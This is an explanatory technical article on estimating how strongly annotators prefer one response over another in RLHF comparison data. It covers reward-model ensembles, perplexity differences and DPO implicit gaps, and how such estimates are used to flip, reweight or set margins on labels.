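# Estimating preference strength with models, and using it to flip, reweight or set margins on comparison pairs

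## What a comparison label leaves out

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on human choices. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The prompt and the two responses, labeled "chosen" and "rejected", form a comparison pair. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of about 160,000 such pairs, collected for Anthropic's early assistants.

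Developers usually use such pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They train it to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A comparison label records which response the annotator picked, but not whether the choice was obvious or close to a coin toss. Preference strength, meaning how much better one response is than the other, has to come from another source. Researchers have tried to estimate it with models, then use the estimate to flip doubtful labels, give some pairs more weight than others, or require a larger margin where one response is clearly better. This can repair bad data, but it can also copy a model's mistakes into good data.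 Whether it helps or harms depends a good deal on what the model's score means.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person picks the chosen response as

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

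where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives a probability near 1. Training then minimises the loss −log σ(Δ), averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when the model assigned a high probability to the choice that the annotator made.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). Its size, which scales the pair's effect on the model, equals the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected.

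| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the labelled choice, σ(Δ) | Loss, −log σ(Δ) | Pull, 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The pair at −2 affects training more than seven times as strongly as the pair at 2. Training therefore focuses mostly on pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. This is desirable when the labels are correct, but it also makes a mislabeled pair one of the most influential examples in the set.

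A reward model's score of 3 means nothing by itself, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, interprets the gap between two responses' scores as the log-odds that a person will prefer one to the other.

Suppose that 75 out of every 100 people would choose response A over response B. The preference share q is then 0.75, the odds are three to one, and the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), are log 3, or about 1.10. A calibrated reward model, whose probabilities match how often people choose each response, scores A 1.10 above B. Training on enough labels would also bring A's lead to 1.10. At that lead, each label for A pushes the lead up with a force of 0.25, and each label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.75. Labels for A are three times as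 common, so the forces cancel.

Real reward models can come close to this, though it isn't guaranteed. Bai and colleagues plotted how often their models agreed with the annotators against the size of the score difference. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) very closely, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrected for possible overconfidence in publicly available preference models by sorting their predictions into bins and replacing each bin's probability with the share of choices observed in it. Calibration also holds only on average. A model is calibrated at a gap of 1.10 if people choose the higher-scored response in 75% of the pairs with that gap, even if some of those pairs have a true share of 0.95 and others of 0.55.

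*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a more basic limit by analyzing what the Bradley-Terry loss recovers without assuming that true scores exist. Scores can reproduce the preference shares only if the odds on every pair equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. For example, if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, then A has to beat C at nine to one, a share of 0.90. No set of scores fits people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When scores that fit do exist, minimizing the loss recovers the true shares. Otherwise, it gives the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation, with more weight on pairs that are compared more often in the data.

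Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model but keeps the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, which favours high reward and penalises the policy (the language model in training) for drifting from a frozen copy, the reference policy. The formula for the best policy under that objective can be rearranged to give the reward of a response y to a prompt x as β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the policy and the reference policy, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels and the implicit reward gap is Δ = β·[log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]. DPO puts this gap into −log σ(Δ) and trains the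 policy directly. The two models start out identical, so every pair begins with a gap of zero and a pull of 0.5, and pairs that the policy comes to order wrongly then pull harder. In the paper's experiments, a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. With β at 0.1, the policy reaches the worked pair's gap of 1.10 when it has raised the odds of A against B to about 59,000 times what they were under the reference policy, though over a long response that takes only a small change at each word.

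### A direction and no strength

The balance of forces in the worked pair needed many labels on the same two responses, but most training pairs have only one. Suppose the single annotator picks A, as three in four would. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.29 at a gap of 1.10 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and the label contains no information that the gap should stop at 1.10. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make the general point that with one hard label per pair and no regularisation, training could in theory push the gaps towards infinity.

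In practice the reward gaps stay finite and carry some information about preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this largely to the smoothness of neural networks. A network gives similar responses similar scores, so opposite labels on similar pairs limit how far a label favouring A can widen the gap. The model therefore infers the gap on a given pair mostly from other pairs. This lets it estimate a strength that the label doesn't record, but the estimate can be wrong for an unusual pair.

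On synthetic data with known true utilities, Kaufmann and colleagues found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on plain labels gave score differences that correlated with the true differences. Their own method, which also ranks pairs by a signal of strength such as the annotator's response time, matched the ordinary model with 61 to 83% of the data. The response times were simulated, so the figures show how much strength information could help, but not how much a real annotation team would gain. However, more detail about strength does not always produce a better model. The statistical analysis in *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to binary ones can significantly improve the recovered ranking of items.

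Bai and colleagues let crowd workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response. They left out comparisons at the weakest setting and treated all the others as binary and of equal weight, so differences in strength among the remaining comparisons went unused.

The alternative is to ask several people about the same pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that split the annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. With only one label each, the two pairs would look alike in the training data. With several annotations per pair, researchers can use the observed fraction as an estimate of the preference share, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). This estimate is expensive, and it is rough when there are few annotators. If four people labelled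 the worked pair, they would all pick A about 32% of the time and split evenly about 21% of the time.

### What the agreement rates showed

Early work on RLHF reported that annotators often disagreed. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The figure comes from about 320 test examples, which they suspected were a poor subsample because their reward model's accuracy was several points lower on them than on the full test set. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that its training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and that labelers who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Later figures are not always higher, though annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed nearly 80% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts.

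Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, took the 63% and the 72.6% as evidence that preference datasets contain incorrect and ambiguous labels, and estimated preference strength for that reason. The inference is weaker than it looks, because an agreement rate of about 63% can come from either errors or honest differences of taste. If two people from the same population label the worked pair, both pick A with probability 0.5625 and both pick B with probability 0.0625, so they agree 62.5% of the time without either making a mistake. If instead every pair has a right answer, which each annotator misses one time in four, they also agree 62.5% of the time. The two cases call for quite different treatment.

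### Three readings of a small or negative gap

A reward gap is ambiguous in the same way on a single pair. When a trained model scores the rejected response as high as the chosen one or higher, three things could have happened.

The label may be wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected response gives a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap over their reward models was −5.86. The label is almost certainly a mistake, and training on it would pull a model at that gap towards the useless answer with a strength of 0.997, nearly the maximum. Label noise means labels that don't match what the annotator or the intended population prefers, and it need not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often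 answer comparison questions without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

People may also disagree about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets. They counted a pair as contested if annotators took opposite sides and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24%. In the samples they read, the most common source of disagreement was how long a response should be. Outright errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, so on most contested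 pairs neither label is a mistake.

In the worked pair, one annotator in four will label B as chosen, sincerely and after careful reading. For those labels, a reward model that predicts the share exactly gives a gap of −1.10. A rule that treats every negative gap as a bad label would count those labels as errors.

The gap may also fail to reflect disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which everyone agreed. Skywork-Reward, a strong public reward model, gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.84 on high-agreement pairs and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. This average can't fall below 0.5, because it covers only the response the model prefers in each pair. That explains part of the high figure for ties, but 0.76 is about the confidence that a real three-to-one majority would justify.

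The last possibility is that the model has seen too little to judge. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring this kind of uncertainty in reward models, traces it to the limited amount of human feedback. A gap near zero may mean either that the model has learned that people split evenly on such responses or that it has learned nothing about them. A model can also produce a large gap when it has learned too little. Anthropic's researchers wrote a test pair in which the better response admits to not knowing how a US presidential election works and the worse one gives a fluent account with wrong numbers. Their reward models strongly preferred the fluent one.

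The difference between ignorance and disagreement is testable because more labels reduce only ignorance. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) splits the total uncertainty about the next label into these two parts, and tests the split on a language model predicting the rolls of 500 three-sided dice of known bias. As the method took in more rolls, its estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while its estimate of the dice's own randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, against a true value of 0.892. Dice are an easy test case. On real human disagreement, sending experts the items that the method marked as least understood removed far more error than sending them the items with the highest total uncertainty, but sending the items with the fewest labels worked about as well. The method also needs several labels on at least some items, which preference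 datasets often lack.

Using preference strength therefore starts with estimating it, for instance from the average gap across the ten reward models of Wang and colleagues, and with some idea of which of these three cases a doubtful pair belongs to. The next step is to use the estimate to reverse or soften the label, change the pair's weight, or set a margin by which the chosen response must win. The estimate has to agree with people whose labels the models never saw, and the adjustment has to produce a language model whose responses people prefer. These need separate checks because a sound estimate can still lead to a harmful adjustment, and a model can improve after an adjustment for reasons unrelated to the estimate.

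## Scoring pairs with an ensemble of reward models

Grading preference labels by averaging the reward gap over several reward models goes back to a January 2024 report by Wang and colleagues at Fudan University. Because a reward model infers each gap largely from other pairs, it can give a pair a negative gap even after training on that pair's label. The group treated such gaps as evidence about the label. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, November 2024) repeated the analysis on a second dataset.

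### The procedure

The main dataset was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 170,000 comparison pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues kept 10% for validation, leaving about 153,000 pairs for training. They then went through four steps.

1. Train ten reward models on the same 153,000 pairs with the usual loss, −log σ(Δ). Each is a version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with 7 billion parameters and one extra layer that outputs the score. Each goes through the data once, in batches of 32. Only the order of the pairs differs between the ten runs.
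2. Score both responses of every pair with each model and subtract. This gives ten reward gaps per pair, Δ₁ to Δ₁₀.
3. Compute the average and the standard deviation of the ten gaps. With M models, the ensemble mean gap is μ̂ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M, and the spread is s = √[((Δ₁ − μ̂)² + … + (Δ_M − μ̂)²)/M].
4. Sort the pairs from the lowest mean gap to the highest.

Suppose three models score the worked pair, on which three in four people prefer response A, and give it gaps of 1.4, 0.9 and 1.0. The mean gap is 1.10, which is the correct log-odds for that share, and the standard deviation is 0.22. Wang and colleagues estimated a pair's preference strength from the mean alone and used the standard deviation to describe the data.

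### What the scores looked like

Three HH-RLHF pairs illustrate what they called incorrect, ambiguous and strong preferences.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one" | A paragraph of sensible advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | A question about the sort of running the user has in mind | An offer to help, with a question about the sort of program the user wants | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
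| A singer's home address | A refusal on legal and ethical grounds | An address, with a warning that it may be out of date | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The first label looks like a slip, and the two replies about running are nearly interchangeable. The third gap is harder to take literally. If 9.16 is read as log-odds, about one person in 9,500 would rather have the address, and a dataset with one label per pair can't support a figure that precise. It is safer to use the mean gap to rank pairs than to treat it as a probability.

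About 25% of pairs in the HH-RLHF training set, some 38,000, had a negative mean gap, and many others had a gap close to zero. The second dataset, from OpenAI, contains Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a human choice between them. About 15% of its pairs had a negative mean gap, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of cleaner labels. But the share also depends on how long the models train. In these runs, accuracy on the training pairs kept rising after the first pass through the data, while accuracy on validation pairs did not. A second pass would therefore have turned some negative gaps positive without any change to the labels, so the 25% is not the rate of labeling errors.

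The spread across models was small for most pairs and large for a few. Wang and colleagues cut each sorted list into twenty groups and found that the average spread was flat in the middle and rose towards both ends. They suggest that models disagree more on grossly mislabeled pairs because training only partly fits the wrong labels, and more on strong preferences because those pairs may contain simple patterns that lead to fragile features.

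Much of the U probably comes from the models scoring on different scales. If two models rank every response identically but one spaces its scores 10% wider, their gaps differ by 0.1 where the gap is 1 and by 0.9 where it is 9. The example pairs fit this fairly well, with a spread of 13% of the mean gap on the study pair and 11% on the address pair. Three pairs are too few to confirm the explanation, but they show that the spread alone is a poor measure of doubt. It is smallest on the running pair, where the ten models probably split about evenly over which reply is better, and largest on the address pair, where all ten surely agreed. Dividing the mean gap by the spread gives a more useful number, which is −7.8 for the study pair, 0.01 for the running pair and 9.3 for the address pair.

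### Checking the scores against GPT-4

To test whether the mean gap tracks label quality, the researchers had GPT-4 choose the better response in each of about 17,000 validation pairs. They sorted the pairs by mean gap, split them into groups of 500, and measured how often the original human label matched GPT-4's choice. The match rate was 16.4% in the lowest group, where the ensemble disagreed most strongly with the human labels, 54.4% in the group with mean gaps nearest zero, and 95.6% in the highest group.

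This is good evidence for the ranking, especially at the ends. A group of 500 is only about 3% of the validation set, whereas a quarter of the training pairs had a negative gap. GPT-4's match rate with the annotator rises from 16% in the lowest group to 54% near zero, so the negative quarter mixes labels that are almost certainly bad with labels that are about as likely to be right as wrong. In the top group, the match rate of 0.956 corresponds to log-odds of only 3.1, well below the 9.16.

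The reliability of these figures depends on how well GPT-4 judges responses. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4's annotations agreed with human ones 91% of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time. This human agreement rate is far above the 63% that Bai and colleagues found, so these annotators were probably judging easier pairs, and the 91% may not hold for HH-RLHF.

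Newer models often disagree about which HH-RLHF labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the dataset's test split by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick. Any two of the three agreed on 60 to 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini confirmed 191 label errors, at least two of the models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Another referee would probably have changed the figure of 0.164, but the rise from 0.164 to 0.956 is too large for the choice of referee to explain.

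GPT-4 and the reward models may also favor the same kinds of responses. Before the preference stage, the group trained Llama 2 on 96,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and they describe starting a reward model from such a model as common practice. Any preferences the reward models picked up from ChatGPT would appear here as agreement with GPT-4.

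### Training on one tenth at a time

Wang and colleagues also tested the ranking by cutting the sorted training set into ten parts of about 15,300 pairs each, training a reward model from scratch on each part, and measuring each model's accuracy on the validation labels.

Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two tenths scored about 50%. The remaining tenths all produced useful models, but the top tenth, with the strongest preferences, did not produce the best one. The summarization data showed a similar pattern, with fewer parts at or below chance. The boundaries between these groups do not fall at a gap of zero. In HH-RLHF, pairs ranked between 20% and 25% had negative gaps, but they are in the third tenth, which produced a model that scored about 50%.

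The model trained on the top tenth overfit. Its training loss fell faster than that of models trained on the other parts while its validation loss rose, and the group concluded that it was learning surface patterns. The set-up may be partly responsible, because the runs lasted about 2,000 steps of 32 pairs, roughly four passes over so small a subset, and repeated passes also led to overfitting in the full-size runs.

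They also built up training sets from either end of the list. When they started from the bottom, it took a large amount of good data to overcome the damage. When they started from the top, validation accuracy did not decline with longer training as long as they left out the suspect pairs.

Random labels would only pull a model's accuracy down to 50%, so accuracy below that requires labels that consistently go against the validation set. These labels may be mistakes, but sincere disagreement would produce the same result. If every pair in the dataset resembled the worked pair and nobody made a slip, every minority label would get a gap of −1.10, and the lowest quarter of the sorted list would contain only honest minority votes. A model trained on that quarter would learn the minority's taste and match 25% of the validation labels. A referee who always sided with the majority would match none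 of the labels in that quarter.

This experiment and the GPT-4 comparison both show that the mean gap finds labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset, but not whether those labels are errors. Some clearly are, such as the label on the study pair. Others may be correct, because some HH-RLHF pairs are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. A model that has learned a blend of the two can give a negative gap to a label that is right by one standard.

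### Ten models, one source of variety

Neither paper derives the number ten, and Wang and colleagues say that they did not fine-tune the estimate. Averaging over M models divides the noise in the mean gap by √M, so ten models cut it to about a third, and halving it again would take forty. This hardly matters for the study pair, which any one of the models would have put far below zero, but it does matter for pairs with gaps near zero. For example, if a pair's gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a single model gives the pair the wrong sign 23% of the time, and the average of ten models does so about 1% of the time.

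Averaging removes only the noise that varies between the models, which here comes from the order of training. Order matters because a pair's effect depends on the model's scores when the pair comes up, and because pairs seen late are likely to influence the final model more than pairs seen early. The ten models share a starting model, a training recipe and every label, so the spread of their scores measures how much the result depends on training order. If the data or the starting model biases all ten in the same direction, the spread won't show it, even with a hundred such models.

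Most of the computation goes into training. One pass over 153,000 pairs takes about 4,800 steps per model, so the ensemble needs about 48,000. Every model then scores both responses in every pair, which adds up to about three million scores. The group ran its experiments on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. They list the extra computation as a limitation but point out that it is needed only once, since a pair's strength becomes an attribute of the dataset, and they released HH-RLHF with the strengths attached. To reduce the computation, they suggest LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model frozen. They tested the method only at 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how differently a much larger model would sort the pairs.

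### Held-out scoring

The group compared the estimates with GPT-4 on validation pairs, whose labels the models had never seen, but they adjusted training pairs using gaps from models that had trained on those same pairs. The loss pushes the gap on every training pair upwards, towards agreement with its label. A training pair's gap therefore combines what the model learned from other pairs with what it learned from the label being checked.

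Suppose that models trained on the rest of the data would give a mislabeled pair a reward gap of −0.4, and that training on the pair's own label adds 0.6. The gap becomes 0.2, and the pair appears to be correctly labeled. A correctly labeled pair whose gap should be 0.4 gets 1.0 and looks stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues rightly note that a gap that stays negative even after training on the label is good evidence that the label is wrong. But a positive gap on a training pair is weak evidence that the label is right. Scoring pairs with models trained on them therefore flags fewer correct labels by mistake but misses more wrong ones.

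The effect was probably modest in their set-up. An ordinary reward model in the November paper reached about 70% accuracy on the original validation labels, so about 30% of unseen pairs had a negative gap, compared with 25% of the training pairs. This comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a single model and the second from an average of ten. Stopping after one pass helped, since training and validation accuracy stayed close during that pass. With two or three passes, the difference would grow, and the ensemble would give positive gaps to more of the wrongly labelled pairs.

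Held-out scoring avoids the problem by computing each pair's gap with a reward model that never trained on that pair's label. The training pairs are split into five folds of about 30,600 pairs. For each fold, a reward model is trained on the other four and then scores the held-out pairs. Repeating this with new training orders gives each pair a mean gap and a spread, as before. For a given number of models, using more folds gives each model more training data but each pair fewer scores.

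| Scheme | Models to train | Share of pairs each model sees | Gaps per pair | Cost, in passes over the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No folds, ten orders | 10 | 100% | 10, none held out | 10 |
| Two folds, five orders | 10 | 50% | 5, all held out | 5 |
| Five folds, two orders | 10 | 80% | 2, all held out | 8 |
| Five folds, ten orders | 50 | 80% | 10, all held out | 40 |

Using two folds takes little compute, but each model will be weaker because it learns from only half the data. Five folds with two orders take less compute than the original ensemble but give a noisier average, which matters mainly for pairs with scores near zero. Training ten models on random 80% samples may be simpler, but it would leave about 11% of the pairs without a held-out score because they would land in all ten samples.

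Pairs that share a prompt or come from the same conversation should go into the same fold. Otherwise, a model can learn about a pair's label from a near-copy in its training data. The score gaps also need a common scale before they are sorted into one list, because a model that spaces its scores more widely will have larger gaps throughout, and its fold would be overrepresented at both ends. A simple fix is to divide each fold's gaps by their typical size.

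The main benefit of held-out scoring is that agreement rates measured on validation pairs should carry over to training pairs. If GPT-4 or a panel of people agrees with 54% of validation labels at a gap near zero, about the same should hold for training pairs at that gap, because the models have not seen the labels in either case. Held-out scoring does not help with mistakes that run through the whole dataset, because the other folds contain them too.

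### Committees from outside the dataset

Using reward models that others have already trained also keeps the labels from influencing the scorer. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports that disagreement between a committee of reward models and the original labels reveals human mistakes, and proposes that annotators work alongside such a committee. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares this approach with the Fudan method on four preference datasets.

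For the Fudan method, they trained eight reward models with different random seeds on the dataset in question and averaged the gaps. They describe eight as the original configuration, though both Fudan papers give ten. For the committee, they used six high-ranking public models from RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. Each member votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. One rule marks a label as unreliable when more than half the members vote against it, and a stricter rule does so only when all six do.

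The committee's members differ in much more than the order of training, so an error peculiar to one of them is less likely to decide the vote. But voting discards the size of the score gaps. Four votes against a label count the same whether the gaps are narrow or wide, so the vote provides little basis for setting a margin or a soft label for the pair. Averaging the raw gaps would not restore this information, because public models score on different scales and the model with the widest scale would dominate. Public reward models also often learn from the same few preference datasets, which makes their votes less independent, and a member that trained on the dataset under review has the same problem as the Fudan ensemble.

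Yeh and Li found that dropping the pairs whose labels a committee majority disputed led to higher-scoring language models than dropping the pairs with the lowest average gap. This held on all four datasets, even though they reported the gap method at its best cutoff. The result is indirect evidence about the estimates because, as they acknowledge, without verified labels they could not measure how many bad labels either method caught or how many good ones it wrongly flagged. When they read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee had flagged, some had correct labels, and many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. A committee can vote against a label because the prompt gives little basis for comparing the responses.

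Outside reward models seem reliable on the pairs they are confident about. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a pretrained reward model's certainty to pick questions for checking annotators. On six human preference datasets, the reward models varied in overall accuracy, but all agreed closely with the human annotations on the pairs they were most certain about. This matches the GPT-4 comparison for the highest-scoring pairs, but it gives little evidence about pairs with scores near or below zero, where decisions about labels are hardest.

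Language models can also form the ensemble. In the pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), several strong models judge each pair after seeing similar pairs labeled by people, which ties their judgments to the annotators' standards. Neither the Fudan ensemble nor a committee of public reward models does this for individual pairs. The pipeline shuffles the order of the two responses to avoid favouring a position, combines repeated answers from each model, and then merges the results across models. It outputs a label without a reward gap, so estimating the strength of the preference requires another model.

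## Estimating strength from one reference model, the policy or the training loss

Estimating each pair's preference strength with an ensemble of ten reward models takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute estimate it from a single reward model, from the probabilities a language model gives to the two responses, or from the policy while it trains. Most of them lose either the averaging of an ensemble or the separation between the scorer and the label.

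### One reward model, trained first and frozen

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) trains a single reward model on the preference dataset with the usual loss, freezes it, and then trains the policy with DPO on the same pairs. It estimates the strength of each preference as the frozen model's reward for the preferred response minus its reward for the rejected one, and uses this gap to set the pair's weight in the DPO loss. The gaps can be computed in one pass before DPO starts and stored as an extra column in the dataset. Training the reward model takes a tenth of the steps needed for the ten-model ensemble of Wang and colleagues.

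The frozen reward gap stays constant while the policy trains, and at the optimum it equals the policy's implicit reward gap. The worked pair's frozen gap of 1.10 is therefore a fixed target for the policy's implicit gap.

The gap depends on a single training order, and the model has already seen the label under review. An ensemble addresses the first weakness and held-out scoring addresses the second. Rho proves that the method tolerates errors in estimating the reward model, but that guarantee offers little protection when the labels are biased toward the wrong response, because a reward model fitted perfectly to them would still give the wrong gaps.

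### The difference in perplexity

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarizes how predictable the model finds a whole text. For a text s of t tokens,

PPL(s) = exp(−(1/t) · Σ log π(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)),

so low perplexity means predictable text. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, compare the two responses by

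PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected).

If the text with the chosen response averages a log-probability of −1.2 per token and the text with the rejected response averages −1.5, PPLDiff is −0.3. Unlike with the reward gap, a negative value supports the label and a positive value counts against it.

The score isn't informative until the language model has learned something about preferences. Kong and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset and scored the pairs with a Llama 2 model that had no preference training. The scores formed one bell curve around zero, with flipped and unflipped pairs mixed together. Their method, PerpCorrect, therefore trains the model on preferences before using it to score pairs.

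1. Train a copy of the language model, the surrogate, with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be good.
2. Compute PPLDiff for every training pair. Fit two bell curves of equal width to the values, one centered at −m for correct labels and one at +m for flipped labels. The fit also estimates ε, the share of flipped labels.
3. Take the training pairs with the lowest values as they stand and those with the highest values with their labels reversed. Add them to the 50 good pairs, train the surrogate further, and score everything again. Each round adds more pairs.
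4. Reverse every label whose PPLDiff lies above the point where the two curves cross, using the round in which the curves overlapped least.

One passage in the paper places the bad labels below the crossing point, which contradicts the paper's definition that higher values mark suspect pairs.

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses only changes the sign of PPLDiff, so the curve for randomly flipped pairs is an exact mirror image of the curve for unflipped ones. With width σ, the curves cross at σ²·log((1−ε)/ε)/(2m). For ε = 0.2 and m = σ = 1, they cross at 0.69, and the method reverses about 16% of all labels. About 23% of those reversals change labels that were correct, and the method misses 38% of the flipped labels. The share of bad labels falls from 20% to about 11%. The extra rounds of training are meant to move the curves further apart.

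Kong and colleagues tested this on Golden HH, a set of about 12,000 training pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. They measured how often the trained policy's responses beat the chosen responses in the test set. Plain DPO reached 53%. PerpCorrect followed by DPO reached 81% with 10 good pairs, 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. With 10% of labels flipped, the gain over plain DPO was about 5 points. On a harder dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations, a smaller model trained with PerpCorrect and DPO reached 68% at 40% noise, against 52% for plain DPO.

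Random flips are an easy case for the method because they produce the mirror image that the fit assumes. Human slips probably fall mostly on close pairs, whose values lie near zero, where the two curves are hardest to separate. The fit would also count honest disagreement as noise. If every pair resembled the worked pair, it would give a noise rate of about 25% and reverse most of the sincere minority votes. The method treats the taste reflected in the 50 good pairs as correct.

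Perplexity has two further problems. The first is that PPLDiff averages over the prompt and the response together, so response length matters even when it shouldn't. For example, a 100-token prompt might have an average log-probability of −3, with a chosen response of 20 tokens averaging −1.0 and a rejected response of 200 tokens averaging −1.2. The chosen response is more predictable, but the log perplexity of prompt and response together is 2.67 for the chosen response and 1.80 for the rejected one. PPLDiff is 0.87, and the pair looks mislabeled only because the rejected response is longer, which gives the unpredictable prompt less weight in the average. The second problem is that a wrong response can be fluent and so have low perplexity. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) gives fluent but hallucinated text as a blind spot of relying on this measure alone, and the confident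 wrong answer about US elections in Anthropic's test pair is an example.

PerpCorrect also takes a fair amount of compute, because the surrogate is as large as the final model and each round retrains it and rescores the whole dataset. Kong and colleagues list this and the need for hand-checked pairs as the method's main limitations.

### The policy's own gap during training

DPO's loss contains the policy's implicit reward gap between the two responses, so training produces an estimate of preference strength at every step with no extra computation. Unlike PPLDiff, this estimate subtracts each response's log-probability under the reference policy, so a fluent response gets credit only for becoming more probable during preference training.

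The gap starts at zero for every pair, so the first readings carry no information, but they improve as training goes on. During the first pass over the data, a reading is held out if it is taken before the update on that pair. However, readings for early pairs come from a nearly untrained policy, while those for late pairs come from a much better one. From the second pass on, each reading is also affected by earlier training on the pair's own label.

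Some methods act on these readings directly. β-DPO, as Rho describes it, averages the gap over each batch and raises β when the average is high. It also samples pairs with a probability that peaks at a preset gap, which thins out both the obvious pairs and the doubtful ones. *RE-PO* (2025) instead re-estimates the probability that each label is correct as training goes on and uses it as the pair's weight. Under the simplest assumption, that a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, Bayes' rule gives this probability as

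(1−ε)·σ(Δ) / [(1−ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·σ(−Δ)].

With ε = 0.2, the probability that the label is right is 0.97 for a gap of 2. It is still 0.35 for a gap of −2, where the policy fairly strongly favors the rejected response.

Noisy labels also shrink the gap used to detect them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the gap settles at the log-odds of the labels in the data, rather than the log-odds of people's actual preferences. If 20% of the worked pair's labels flip at random, the share of labels favoring A drops from 0.75 to 0.65 and the gap from 1.10 to 0.62. At 40%, the share is 0.55 and the gap only 0.20, which is hard to tell from a tie.

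Their experiments show the same loss of contrast. They flipped known shares of the labels in Reddit summarization data and in Anthropic's dialogue data, then trained a small network to turn the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses into a weight between 0 and 1. With 20% of the summarization labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On the dialogue data, they were 0.54 and 0.39 at 20%, and 0.52 and 0.50 at 40%. This is indirect evidence about the gap between the two rewards, because the weights also depend on how well the network learned. The dialogue data also probably had more doubtful labels to begin with. Still, at 40% the policy's gap seems to have been almost no help in separating good dialogue labels from bad ones.

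### Loss on held-out pairs

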